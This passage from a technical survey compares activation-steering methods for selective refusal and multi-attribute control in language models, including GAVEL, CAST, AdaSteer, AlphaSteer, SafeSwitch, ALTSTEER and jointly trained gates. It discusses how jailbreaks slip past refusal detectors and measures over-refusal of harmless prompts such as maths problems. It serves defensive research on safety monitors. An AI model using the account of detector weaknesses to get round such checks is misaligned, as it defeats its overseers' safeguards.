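AND requires every condition to hold, which makes a rule more specific. Two detectors with false alarm rates of 2% would wrongly fire together on only 0.04% of prompts if their errors were independent. But AND also causes more misses. If each detector independently catches 80% of its targets, both fire on only 64% of the prompts that meet both conditions.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a system around such rules. Its detectors look for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools. A small neural network reads the activations as the model generates text and estimates which elements are present. Ordinary logic then combines them. The rule for phishing, for example, is

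creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

An element of a rule counts as present if it appears anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation in the experiments. Padding a harmful conversation with harmless chatter therefore doesn't dilute the evidence, as averaging would. In a test of such padding, the system still caught over 85% of violations in every category. The drawback is that a long innocent conversation is more likely than a short one to contain all the elements of a rule.

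The researchers wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse and tested them on simulated conversations with a Mistral model. For each kind, the harmless conversations covered closely related subjects, such as questions about ethnic cultures for the racism rule. AUC in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random violation above a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

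| Detector | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| One activation classifier per kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.00 |

CAST performs very poorly here, but the comparison may be unfair. On tax scams its AUC was 0.08, far worse than guessing, and reversing the comparison direction would have given 0.92. The direction chosen during setup was apparently wrong for the test conversations. Those conversations also had 7 to 18 exchanges, whereas Lee and colleagues designed and tested CAST on single prompts.

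The activation classifiers rank conversations almost as well as GAVEL, so the main benefit of GAVEL's rules is fewer false alarms. That benefit depends on the kind of conversations being monitored. On everyday conversations from the UltraChat dataset, GAVEL's false positive rate was 8.8%. If that rate counts every conversation where any of the nine rules fired, an average false positive rate of about 1% per rule would be enough to produce it.

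A vague rule can also match harmless text, even when the detector is precise. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is "creating content AND electoral politics", which a school essay about voting could satisfy. Rozenfeld and colleagues allow a rule to trigger steering, but they tested only detection.

Other systems build rules from the features of sparse autoencoders. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) applies logical rules to concepts found in these features, and can also steer toward or away from a concept by changing the activations along its direction. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) learns its rules from labeled examples instead of having them written by hand. Across 24 tasks, these rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates (AND, OR, NOT and XOR). They were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a classifier with access to about 16,000 features.

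A person can easily check rules this small, but 80% accuracy is a poor basis for automatic refusal. If five such monitors each wrongly flagged 20% of harmless inputs and their errors were independent, a rule joining them with OR would flag 67% of those inputs.

### Toolkits

The original CAST library accepts lists of condition vectors, behavior vectors and rules written as "if C1 then B1". *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader toolkit that includes CAST and can run several steering methods in one pipeline, including methods that change the prompt or the choice of output words. The toolkit runs on Hugging Face's standard library, which is convenient for experiments but much slower than software built for serving many users.

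*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for heavier use, built on vLLM, a fast engine for running language models. The toolkit can limit steering to particular tokens or positions. When several vectors apply at the same position, the developer chooses whether to add them or let one take priority. Conflicting refusal rules need the priority option. With three vectors applied at every layer, the engine kept 81% to 91% of its normal speed when processing many requests together. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for the same engine that can record activations and change the steering vector, layers and strength for each request. A developer could use the recorded activations to evaluate a rule in ordinary code, then send the request again with the right steering settings, though this means processing the prompt twice.

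## What can replace a fixed on/off threshold in selective refusal?

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer replace CAST's all-or-nothing gate with a steering strength that varies with the activation. SafeSwitch and ALTSTEER keep a threshold, but SafeSwitch uses a trained detector and ALTSTEER changes what happens after the gate opens. In an independent test, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer blocked more harmful prompts than CAST on average and refused fewer harmless ones, but they damaged general knowledge more.

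### What goes wrong at a threshold

In CAST's online demonstration, a drop in similarity of little more than 0.001 would have switched on the refusal vector for some ordinary prompts.

A fixed threshold can also misclassify whole categories of prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied CAST to three models and tested them on two sets of maths problems. All three scored zero on both sets, although without steering they solved 79% to 96% of the easier one, GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. With CAST, the same models still answered 76% to 94% of XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, so the gate is probably detecting something other than harm, such as how much a prompt differs from everyday instructions.

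New languages are a problem too. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks that included harmful requests in languages with little training data. With CAST, Gemma 2 resisted 4% of these and Qwen 2.5 resisted 9%, about as few as without steering. Llama 3.1 resisted 46%, down from 67%.

Even with a perfect detector, we would still have to choose how strongly to steer the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the strength needed to make a model refuse rises almost linearly as the prompt's activation moves away from the refusing side. A single strength is therefore too weak for some jailbreaks or stronger than needed for others.

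### Setting the strength from two positions

AdaSteer uses this relationship to choose the strength. It measures the activation at the last token of the prompt along two difference-in-means directions:

- The rejection direction, d_R, is the mean over harmful prompts the model refuses minus the mean over harmful prompts it answers.
- The harmfulness direction, d_H, is the mean over harmless prompts it answers minus the mean over harmful prompts it answers. Despite the name, a higher position means a more harmless prompt.

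If μ is the average activation of the harmful prompts that the model answers, the two positions are

p_R = (h − μ) · d_R
p_H = (h − μ) · d_H

Each position sets one strength through a straight line, and the method then adds two vectors:

λ_R = w_R p_R + b_R
λ_H = w_H p_H + b_H
h′ = h + λ_R v_R + λ_H v_H

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how much steering made it refuse each one. For the second, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much steering in the other direction made it answer. They then adjusted both lines on a validation set, using a small number of jailbreaks.

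The table shows average values for Llama 3.1. AutoDAN, ReNeLLM and GCG are methods of generating jailbreaks, and AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions.

| Prompts | p_R | Rejection strength λ_R | p_H | Compliance strength λ_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | -74.8 | 0.22 | -17.4 | 0.03 |
| ReNeLLM | -65.1 | 0.13 | -25.6 | -0.11 |
| GCG | -26.4 | 0.08 | -17.0 | 0.01 |
| XSTest (harmless) | -40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
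| AlpacaEval (harmless) | -51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

GCG jailbreaks and harmless XSTest prompts are steered equally toward refusal, so only the second position separates them. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance vector in Llama, resistance to jailbreaks stayed at 92%, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 98% to 74%.

AdaSteer measures two directions but seems to push along only one. The paper defines the compliance vector as

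v_H = (d_R · d_H) d_R

which is a multiple of the rejection vector. The net strength at each layer is then λ_R + λ_H (d_R · d_H). This would explain why replacing the compliance vector with a reversed rejection vector changed the results only modestly.

Across seven kinds of jailbreak, AdaSteer raised average resistance from 30–45% to 86–92%, depending on the model, while CAST reached 34–63%. With AdaSteer, Llama and Gemma answered more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but Qwen answered fewer, falling from 95% to 91%. On AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 48–50% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality.

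### A map that ignores harmless activations

AlphaSteer computes the whole push from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want a matrix Δ for which Δh is zero on harmless prompts and equals the refusal vector r on harmful ones.

Let the columns of a matrix H_b be the activations of many harmless prompts. Leaving all of them unchanged requires ΔH_b = 0, so each row of Δ must be orthogonal to every harmless activation. The vectors that meet this condition form the null space of H_b. AlphaSteer finds Δ in four steps:

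1. Compute H_b H_bᵀ. This matrix has the same null space, because xᵀH_b H_bᵀx = ‖H_bᵀx‖², which is zero only if x is orthogonal to every column of H_b. Its size doesn't grow with the number of prompts.
2. Find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, make them the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P removes every part that lies along a direction the harmless prompts use.
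3. Write Δ = MP. Then ΔH_b = M(PH_b) = 0 for any matrix M.
4. Choose M by least squares so that MP turns the activations of harmful prompts into r as closely as possible, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting.

For example, suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0), (5, 0) and (-1, 0). The matrix H_b H_bᵀ has 4 + 25 + 1 = 30 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (0, 1), so P turns (x, y) into (0, y).

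Now let r = (1, 2), and let the only harmful example be (3, 4). P turns this into (0, 4), which M must turn into (1, 2). Ignoring the penalty, the result is

Δ(x, y) = (y/4) × (1, 2)

At λ = 1, the method pushes different activations as follows:

| Activation | Push |
|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (5, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| (3, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| (3, 4) | (1, 2) |

There is no threshold, so a borderline prompt gets a small push. With a second harmful example at (3, 2), no multiple of y could give exactly r for both. The least-squares fit would be 0.3y, which gives 0.6r for the second example and 1.2r for the first.

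Something similar holds in thousands of dimensions. Because the target is the same r for every harmful prompt, the fitted matrix can only produce multiples of r:

Δh = (w · h) r

where w is orthogonal to the harmless activations. AlphaSteer is therefore ordinary steering with a soft gate, w · h.

The guarantee covers only directions present in the activations of the sampled harmless prompts. In the example, a harmless prompt on a new topic with activation (2, 4) would get the full refusal vector, while a disguised harmful prompt at (4, 0) would get no push. A prompt at (3, -4) would get a push away from refusal. Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, which means harmless prompts get a small push instead of none.

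In their tests on seven kinds of jailbreak, resistance rose from 48% to 92% in Llama 3.1, from 21% to 97% in Qwen 2.5 and from 25% to 98% in Gemma 2. Scores on maths and XSTest stayed within 3 points of the unsteered models' scores. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped nearly all jailbreaks, but Llama then answered only 4% of XSTest.

### Predicting whether the model will comply

A harmful prompt needs no intervention if the model is going to refuse it anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built this idea into SafeSwitch. They train two small neural networks, or probes, on the model's activations. One estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

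p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful prompt) × p(model complies)

SafeSwitch multiplies two probabilities and intervenes if the product exceeds 0.5. A prompt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, so SafeSwitch intervenes. A prompt with 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.27, so it does not. The threshold is still hard, and a prompt with 0.7 for both probabilities falls just below it at 0.49.

The harmfulness probe reads only the prompt, because adding generated text makes it less accurate. The compliance probe is more accurate after the model has written a few words, so it reads the activation after three generated tokens. With this arrangement, the combined detector had an F1 score above 0.9 on Llama 3.1.

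When SafeSwitch intervenes, it adds trained weights to the matrix that turns the final activation into word probabilities, instead of using a steering vector. Han and colleagues trained these weights, called the refusal head, on refusals that include an explanation. In Llama, the share of refusals with an explanation rose from 33% to 70%.

The four models tested answered 58% to 81% of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench without SafeSwitch and 7% to 11% with it. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, barely changed, but the models did worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Llama's score fell from 73.5 to 62.5, and Ministral's from 79.0 to 55.5. The probes raised false alarms on questions about historical events and on games or films about crime. They also missed harmful requests hidden among safe ones.

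The gains partly carried over to unfamiliar requests. When Han and colleagues trained the refusal head without SORRY-Bench examples, Llama answered 30% of that benchmark's harmful requests, compared with 7% after training on both datasets. But they describe restricting only the refusal head's training data, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the probes work on new kinds of prompts.

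### Refusing first, then offering an alternative

A correct refusal can still be unhelpful, so *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026) combines a refusal vector with an alternative vector that steers the model toward an explanation and a safe suggestion. The alternative vector is the difference in means between refusals with an explanation and bare refusals of the same requests, with the component along the refusal vector removed.

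The balance between the two changes during the answer. At generated token i, with a maximum length T of 512 tokens, the strengths are

refusal: λ_ref (1 − √(i/T))
alternative: λ_alt (1 + √(i/T))

Their Llama model starts with a steering strength of 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. At token 128, √(128/512) = 0.5, so the refusal strength falls to 0.75 and the alternative strength rises to 1.5. By token 512 they would be 0 and 2.

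Changing the strengths gradually seems to matter. In a test with the gate switched off, 80% of answers to JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, both refused and offered an alternative when the strengths changed gradually. This fell to 53% with constant strengths and 12% with an abrupt switch from refusal to the alternative after the first sentence. Adjusting the strengths to the current activation did slightly better than gradual change, at 83%.

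ALTSTEER steers only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal vector, averaged across all layers, is above zero. Kwon and colleagues compared this signal in Llama 3.1 with CAST and with Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with typical harmful and harmless activations. They built ALTSTEER's and Latent Guard's signals from one set of malicious prompts and the everyday tasks in Alpaca, then tested all three methods on maths problems and a different set of harmful requests. CAST's threshold classified many maths problems as harmful, while Latent Guard missed many harmful requests. ALTSTEER's signal separated the two groups more consistently.

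However, zero is still a hard threshold. The reported accuracy figures imply that the gate catches 77% of harmful prompts in Llama and 81% in Qwen, and wrongly flags about 2% and 0.6% of harmless prompts, respectively. Moving the threshold in Qwen from 0 to -0.1 would make the gate wrongly flag about 90% of harmless prompts.

ALTSTEER's gate also opens only when the model already leans toward refusing, so it leaves alone the prompts furthest from refusal, which AdaSteer pushes hardest. ALTSTEER is therefore a way to improve refusals, not a defense against jailbreaks. In Llama, it left refusal rates on four sets of harmful requests unchanged or lowered them by about 1 percentage point. On one of these sets, AdvBench, it raised the share of answers that both refused and offered an alternative from 13% to 79%. Qwen already offered alternatives in most of its refusals and changed little.

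With steering, 18% of the alternatives in Llama's answers across the four sets contained information that could help with the harmful request, up from 8.6% without steering. Because alternatives also became three times as common, the share of all answers containing such information rose from about 2% to 13%. Safe suggestions are useful, but this seems a large risk to take for requests about weapons or serious crime.

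### Do the gains hold up in other researchers' tests?

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, and it does not promote a steering method. For each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, it started with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its harmful words. The table shows averages over the four models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

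| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 | 0 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 90.3 | 51.6 | -16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.4 | -1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | -6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | -7.0 |

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer beat CAST on both kinds of prompt, so replacing the threshold seems to help. But CAST has the smallest effect on general knowledge, probably in part because its hard gate adds nothing when closed, while a soft gate usually adds at least a little. AlphaSteer lost about 10 points in both Mistral and Gemma, a poor result for a method designed to leave harmless prompts alone.

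The averages also hide large differences between models. In Llama, the three gated methods answered only 65% to 74% of the harmless prompts. AlphaSteer mostly refused the ones with the same structure as a harmful request, while CAST's mistakes in Gemma came more from harmful words. The score combines the two translations with the other variants, so it doesn't show how well the methods handle new languages.

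Kwon and colleagues also retested three older methods on harmless prompts. These results deserve more caution because the researchers were comparing the methods with their own.

| Method | XSTest answered, Llama (%) | GSM8K correct, Llama (%) | XSTest answered, Qwen (%) | GSM8K correct, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6 | 74.6 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 87.6 | 0.4 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
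| AdaSteer | 94.4 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

Qwen's collapse on maths under AdaSteer shows that varying the steering strength doesn't prevent large errors on unfamiliar topics. AdaSteer also reduced Qwen's refusals of harmful requests in JailbreakBench from 95% to 71%, perhaps because the compliance vector acted on the wrong prompts. SafeSwitch, by contrast, leaves maths almost unchanged but refuses many more prompts that only sound dangerous.

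Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. With CAST, Qwen resisted 1% of ReNeLLM jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' test and 100% in Sheng and colleagues'. CAST's maths scores were near zero, but Canesse and colleagues, who tuned every method on separate validation prompts, measured only small losses on MMLU. Its failure on maths may therefore be due as much to the chosen settings as to the hard threshold.

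AlphaSteer's lead is uncertain for similar reasons. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) finds that AlphaSteer has a worse trade-off than a rival method in three models, especially Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had reported almost no loss.

### What if someone tries to mislead the detector?

Detectors don't reliably catch prompts written to fool them. Zhao and colleagues argue that CAST misses many jailbreaks because it learns to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, while jailbreaks are made to look harmless. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer do much better on known jailbreaks, but both still let some through.

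These tests probably also overstate how well the methods resist a determined attacker. They use a fixed list of jailbreaks from existing attack methods, which target the language model, not the detector added to it. An attacker who can study the whole system could look for prompts that get past both.

### Would a separate classifier do as well?

A simpler design runs a separate classifier on each prompt and returns a fixed refusal if the classifier flags it. These papers leave this design out of their main comparisons, so the case for preferring steering rests mostly on argument.

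The simple design has advantages. If the classifier passes a prompt, the model answers as it normally would, so maths and general knowledge suffer only when the classifier makes a mistake. Refusal is certain for any prompt the classifier flags, whereas a refusal vector can fail. Danube 3 still answered some harmful prompts with the vector always on. A separate classifier also works with models whose activations the developer cannot access, and the developer can update it without changing the model.

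A classifier that reads only the prompt requires running a second model on every prompt, while an activation gate reuses activations the main model has already computed. Activations can also show whether this particular model is about to comply, which can only be estimated from the prompt. SafeSwitch's second probe uses this information.

Steering can push the model only partway toward refusal on a borderline prompt, so that it may still answer, and can also shape the refusal to fit the request. But a second prompt can shape the refusal too. Kwon and colleagues tested a program that looks for bare refusals in the model's output and asks the model to rewrite them with a safe suggestion. The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that contained both a refusal and an alternative.

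| Harmful prompts | No steering | ALTSTEER | Detect and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 34.1 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| AdvBench | 12.9 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 |

Rewriting did at least as well on every set. It averaged 1.61 model calls per prompt, compared with one for ALTSTEER, but the tests used harmful prompts. If 1% of a product's prompts were harmful and the program rarely rewrote other answers, the average would be about 1.006 calls, a negligible increase, although users whose requests triggered a rewrite would wait longer.

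A developer can also choose the detector and the response separately. For example, a program could use SafeSwitch's probes to flag a prompt and then return a fixed message. A fixed message is probably better than steering for a topic that an operator bans outright, because it needs no second language model and always refuses once the detector flags a prompt. Steering makes more sense when a flat refusal would be a bad answer, such as when someone asks about a dangerous drug combination and needs a warning.

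## Can several vectors each have their own gate at the same time?

Yes, but gates that work well alone often set poor strengths when several vectors are active. Gurgurov and colleagues steered nine models toward an output language and a behavior at the same time. Gates trained separately scored 64.8 out of 100 on average, while gates trained together scored 82.5. Both versions used the same vectors at the same layers, so only the strengths differed.

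### How one vector disturbs another vector's gate

CAST checks its conditions at early layers, before it adds any refusal vector. But if a method steers at many layers, a vector added at an early layer changes the activations that every later gate uses to compute its strength.

Suppose two steering vectors are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the strength of the second vector at some layer is

α₂ = w₂ · h + b₂

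with w₂ = (-0.5, 0.2) and b₂ = 1. For an unsteered activation of (1, 2), the gate gives

α₂ = -0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 0.9

Now suppose that an earlier layer has added 2d₁ and that the layers in between change nothing else. The activation is (3, 2), and the gate gives

α₂ = -1.5 + 0.4 + 1 = -0.1

The model should have received a strong push along d₂ but gets a slight push the other way. In general, adding α₁d₁ changes the later strength by α₁(w₂ · d₁). This change can be large even when the steering vectors are orthogonal, as they are here, because the gate's weights w₂ need not point along d₂. Orthogonalizing the vectors therefore doesn't solve the problem. Training the second gate alone doesn't push w₂ · d₁ toward zero, because d₁ is never active during that training.

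Gates adapt to the context, but they introduce a new kind of interference, in which one vector changes how strongly another is applied. This can't happen when each vector has a fixed strength.

### Setting strengths from the next token

An early method avoids training gates at all. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, recalculate each vector's strength at every generated token. They do this by measuring how much the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities:

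1. Compute the probabilities without steering, and again with the vector at a strength of 2.
2. From each set of probabilities, keep the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share, such as 50%, and merge the two lists.
3. Rescale both sets of probabilities so that each sums to 1 over the merged list. Call them p (unsteered) and q (steered).
4. Set α to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how different p and q are. If it exceeds 2, use 2.

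Suppose the merged list contains one English word and one Italian word, and the vector steers toward Italian. At the start of the answer, p might be (0.9, 0.1) and q might be (0.1, 0.9). With natural logarithms, the strength is

0.9 × log(9) + 0.1 × log(1/9) ≈ 1.76

After a few Italian words, the unsteered model probably continues in Italian. If p is now (0.2, 0.8) and q is still (0.1, 0.9), the strength falls to about 0.04.

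Scalena and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They combined a target language with informal writing in some tests and with unsafe answers in others. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model.

In most cases, the dynamic strengths gave the best balance between control and fluency. Text steered for both language and informality generally had both properties. Prompting with examples of both properties worked worse, because the model switched language but mostly didn't write informally. Other steering strategies also achieved good control with only small increases in perplexity, so the gain over a well-chosen constant strength seems modest. The bigger benefit is that the developer doesn't have to tune a separate strength for each property.

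The strengths usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. The language vector was hardly needed once the answer contained a few complete words in the target language, and the strength of the vector for unsafe answers fell once the model had begun to comply. This helps explain why steering at a constant strength damages text, since it continues at that strength long after it has had its effect.

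Steering only the first token isn't enough. In one example, the Italian vector made the model begin with "Due", Italian for "two", but the model continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

The divergence measures how much a vector changes the probabilities but not whether the change is an improvement, so a vector that produces gibberish could also get a high strength. As Gurgurov and colleagues point out, the method also sets each vector's strength without accounting for how the other vectors change the activations at that token. It also needs two forward passes for each token instead of one.

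### Learning the vectors and gates together

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduce MAT-STEER, which learns both the steering vectors and their gates. For each attribute t, the gate is

gₜ = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

where a is the activation and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(-3) = 0.05. The method adds Σₜ gₜvₜ to the activation and then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

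Each gate takes a separate value at each token of the prompt. In "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for reducing bias should be nearly open at "harmed" and nearly closed at "the". MAT-STEER steers at a single layer, and all its gates use the activation before any vector is added, so no vector can affect another's gate.

Training uses examples of good and bad answers for each attribute and minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

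- Matching makes the steered activations from bad answers resemble those from good answers. It compares the whole distributions, not just their averages.
- Preservation penalizes open gates on good answers, which need no correction.
- Sparsity penalizes open gates on bad answers, so that few vectors act on any one token.
- Orthogonality penalizes the squared cosine similarity between each pair of vectors.

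The matching term is calculated with all the vectors active, so training can adjust each gate to the others' effects.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. These scores were 2 to 3 points higher than those of the best competing steering method on each test.

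They also added the penalties one at a time and measured accuracy on the truthfulness test.

| Training terms | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Matching only | 53.8 |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.4 |
| Matching and preservation | 55.5 |
| Matching and sparsity | 56.7 |
| All four, without rescaling | 59.9 |
| All four, with rescaling | 61.9 |

Limiting when the vectors act helped more than using an orthogonality penalty to keep their directions apart. The penalty alone added only half a point, perhaps because the vectors already overlapped little.

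Each of these tests scores only one attribute, so they don't show that the model can express several in one answer. A test on HelpSteer comes closer because GPT-4 scored written answers for five qualities. MAT-STEER had the higher average in 55.8% of comparisons with its strongest competitor. But two of the five qualities are complexity and verbosity, so a longer answer could get a higher average without being more helpful.

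Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce MAT-STEER for their comparison but found it hard to tune. The second attribute often had little visible effect, so they left the method out. They note that this doesn't prove the method ineffective, but it suggests balancing four training terms is difficult in practice.

### A separate gate at every layer

Gurgurov and colleagues simplify the training by fixing the directions in advance. For each attribute and layer, they compute a difference-in-means vector from 900 examples with the attribute and 900 without it, and scale it to length 1. Call it d. They then train only the gate:

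α = w · h + b
h′ = h + αd

With two attributes, A and B, the second formula becomes

h′ = h + α_A d_A + α_B d_B

Both gates at a layer use the same activation h, taken before either vector is added at that layer. But h already contains the effects of both vectors at all earlier layers. In a 32-layer model, two attributes require 64 gates, and nearly all of them use activations that the other attribute's vector has changed.

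The gates have no sigmoid or threshold, so α can be large, zero or negative. A negative α pushes the activation away from the attribute, which can correct for an overly strong push at an earlier layer.

To train a gate, the researchers run the model on 60 prompts paired with answers that show the attribute. Training adjusts w and b to make each next token in the answers more likely. A larger Qwen model generated most of the behavior examples, and the language examples came from existing translations.

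This objective alone can leave the gates almost closed, likely because training gives the model the beginning of the correct answer. If that beginning is in German, the model will probably continue in German without much steering, so training does little to open the gate. When the model later writes its own answer, it has to start in German without a German opening to continue.

The researchers therefore add an anchor penalty. The full loss for a single gate is

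L = (prediction error) + λ × average of (α − α\*)²

where the average covers all layers and tokens, and α\* is a constant strength that works well for the model. Suppose α\* is 3 and the gate outputs are 1 and 4. The squared distances are 4 and 1, with an average of 2.5, so λ = 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss. The gate can still depart from α\*, but only where this improves the predictions enough. Removing the penalty lowered the average score for single attributes from 86.6 to 81.9 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 78.6 to 75.3 in a 3-billion-parameter one.

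The study compares three ways of preparing the gates for a pair of attributes:

- Independent: train each attribute's gates alone, then use both sets together without changes.
- Sequential: keep the first attribute's gates fixed and train the second attribute's gates with both vectors active.
- Joint: start from the separately trained gates and continue training both sets with both vectors active.

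The anchor penalty applies only when the gates are trained alone.

### The test on 126 pairs

The nine models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families and had 2 to 14 billion parameters. The nine target languages were English, German, Japanese, Russian, Korean, Spanish, Italian, Arabic and Polish. The 14 behavior directions were the opposite ends of seven scales: step-by-step or direct answers, humorous or serious, formal or informal, compliant or refusing, truthful or deceptive, biased or unbiased, and toxic or nontoxic.

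The 126 pairs combined each language with each behavior. Most of the questions were in a mixture of languages, so a model often had to switch to the target language. Each pair's score is the harmonic mean of its scores for language, behavior and, where needed, relevance. The table shows each method's average over all nine models and its lowest and highest average for a single model.

| Method | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
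|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | 77.1 | 86.6 |
| Sequential gates | 78.3 | 74.3 | 83.0 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 63.2 | 78.5 |
| Independent gates | 64.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | 24.3 | 64.7 |
| *ORBIT* | 48.2 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 25.2 | 69.1 |

Joint gates had the highest score in every model. Their scores also varied less between languages. With constant strengths, the average was 70.6 for English and 26.5 for Arabic, while joint gates averaged 82.5 and 79.7. In a test of 108 combinations of a language, a style and a safety-related behavior, joint gates averaged at least 80 in every model.

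### What the gap says about interference

When steering one attribute at a time, separately trained gates scored 84.1 on average, compared with 74.8 for constant strengths. With two attributes at once, the score for separately trained gates fell by 19 points. Training the gates together brought it back up to 82.5, even though steering two attributes is harder because both have to appear in the same answer.

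Joint training cannot change the directions, yet it recovered those points, so most of the loss for these pairs must come from unsuitable strengths. The low cosine similarities that Gurgurov and colleagues measured between the vectors also fit this explanation.

The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model shows most clearly that one vector can disturb another's gate.

| Method | One attribute | Two attributes |
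|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Independent gates | 84.0 | 50.8 |
| Joint gates | – | 82.5 |

The gates were slightly better than constant strengths when used alone, but 14 points worse when used together. Adding another vector can change a gate's output but not a constant strength, which probably explains the extra loss. Independent gates still beat constant strengths in the other eight models, so the benefit of adapting to the context usually outweighed the harm from these changes.

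Sequential training recovered 13.5 points of the 17.7-point gap between independently and jointly trained gates, or about three quarters. Adjusting one vector's gates to the other vector is therefore often enough, though adjusting both works better.

Part of the gap might also come from the joint gates' second round of training, which uses answers chosen for the combination. The extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the gain, since training single gates for longer reportedly didn't help. But a gate for German might work better on humorous German text simply because it was trained on some. Continuing to train each gate alone on the combined examples could test this.

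In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training the gates together improved the score only when they had first been trained separately. Training them together from random values gave 72.1, slightly below the 73.3 for independent gates, while starting from separately trained gates gave 83.2. The gates seem to need to learn each attribute before they learn to share the activations.

The results provide little evidence about vectors that oppose each other, because every pair in the main test combined a language with a behavior, and a text can easily be both Polish and funny. A concise tone and an expert tone conflict more directly. Joint gates could raise both strengths to compensate, but the total push would still have to be larger, with the same risk to coherence.

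### How the gates change when trained together

Gurgurov and colleagues found that joint training in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model led the gates to activate the vectors at the same layers rather than at different ones. The table compares the gates before and after joint training, averaged over the combinations they tested.

| Measure | Independent gates | Joint gates |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.080 | 0.459 |
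| Sign agreement | 0.713 | 0.394 |
| Interference ratio | 0.765 | 0.793 |

Coactivation is the average of |α_A × α_B| over layers and generated tokens, where α_A and α_B are the strengths of the two vectors. If both strengths were always equal in size, the change in coactivation would mean that each rose from about 0.28 to 0.68. The joint gates therefore tend to apply both vectors more strongly at the same layers and tokens.

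After joint training, the two vectors' strengths have opposite signs in about 61% of positions, compared with 29% before. In those positions, one of the vectors is subtracted, which pushes the activation away from the attribute the developer wants.

This makes the gates harder to interpret as measures of how much German or humor the text still lacks. Some of the negative strengths probably correct for pushes at earlier layers. Training may also have produced a mixture of the two directions that changes the output in a useful way neither direction was meant to.

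Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the rise in the interference ratio, introduced earlier, as a sign that the vectors cancel less. But the ratio also rises when one strength becomes larger than the other. For orthogonal vectors it is

√(α_A² + α_B²) / (|α_A| + |α_B|)

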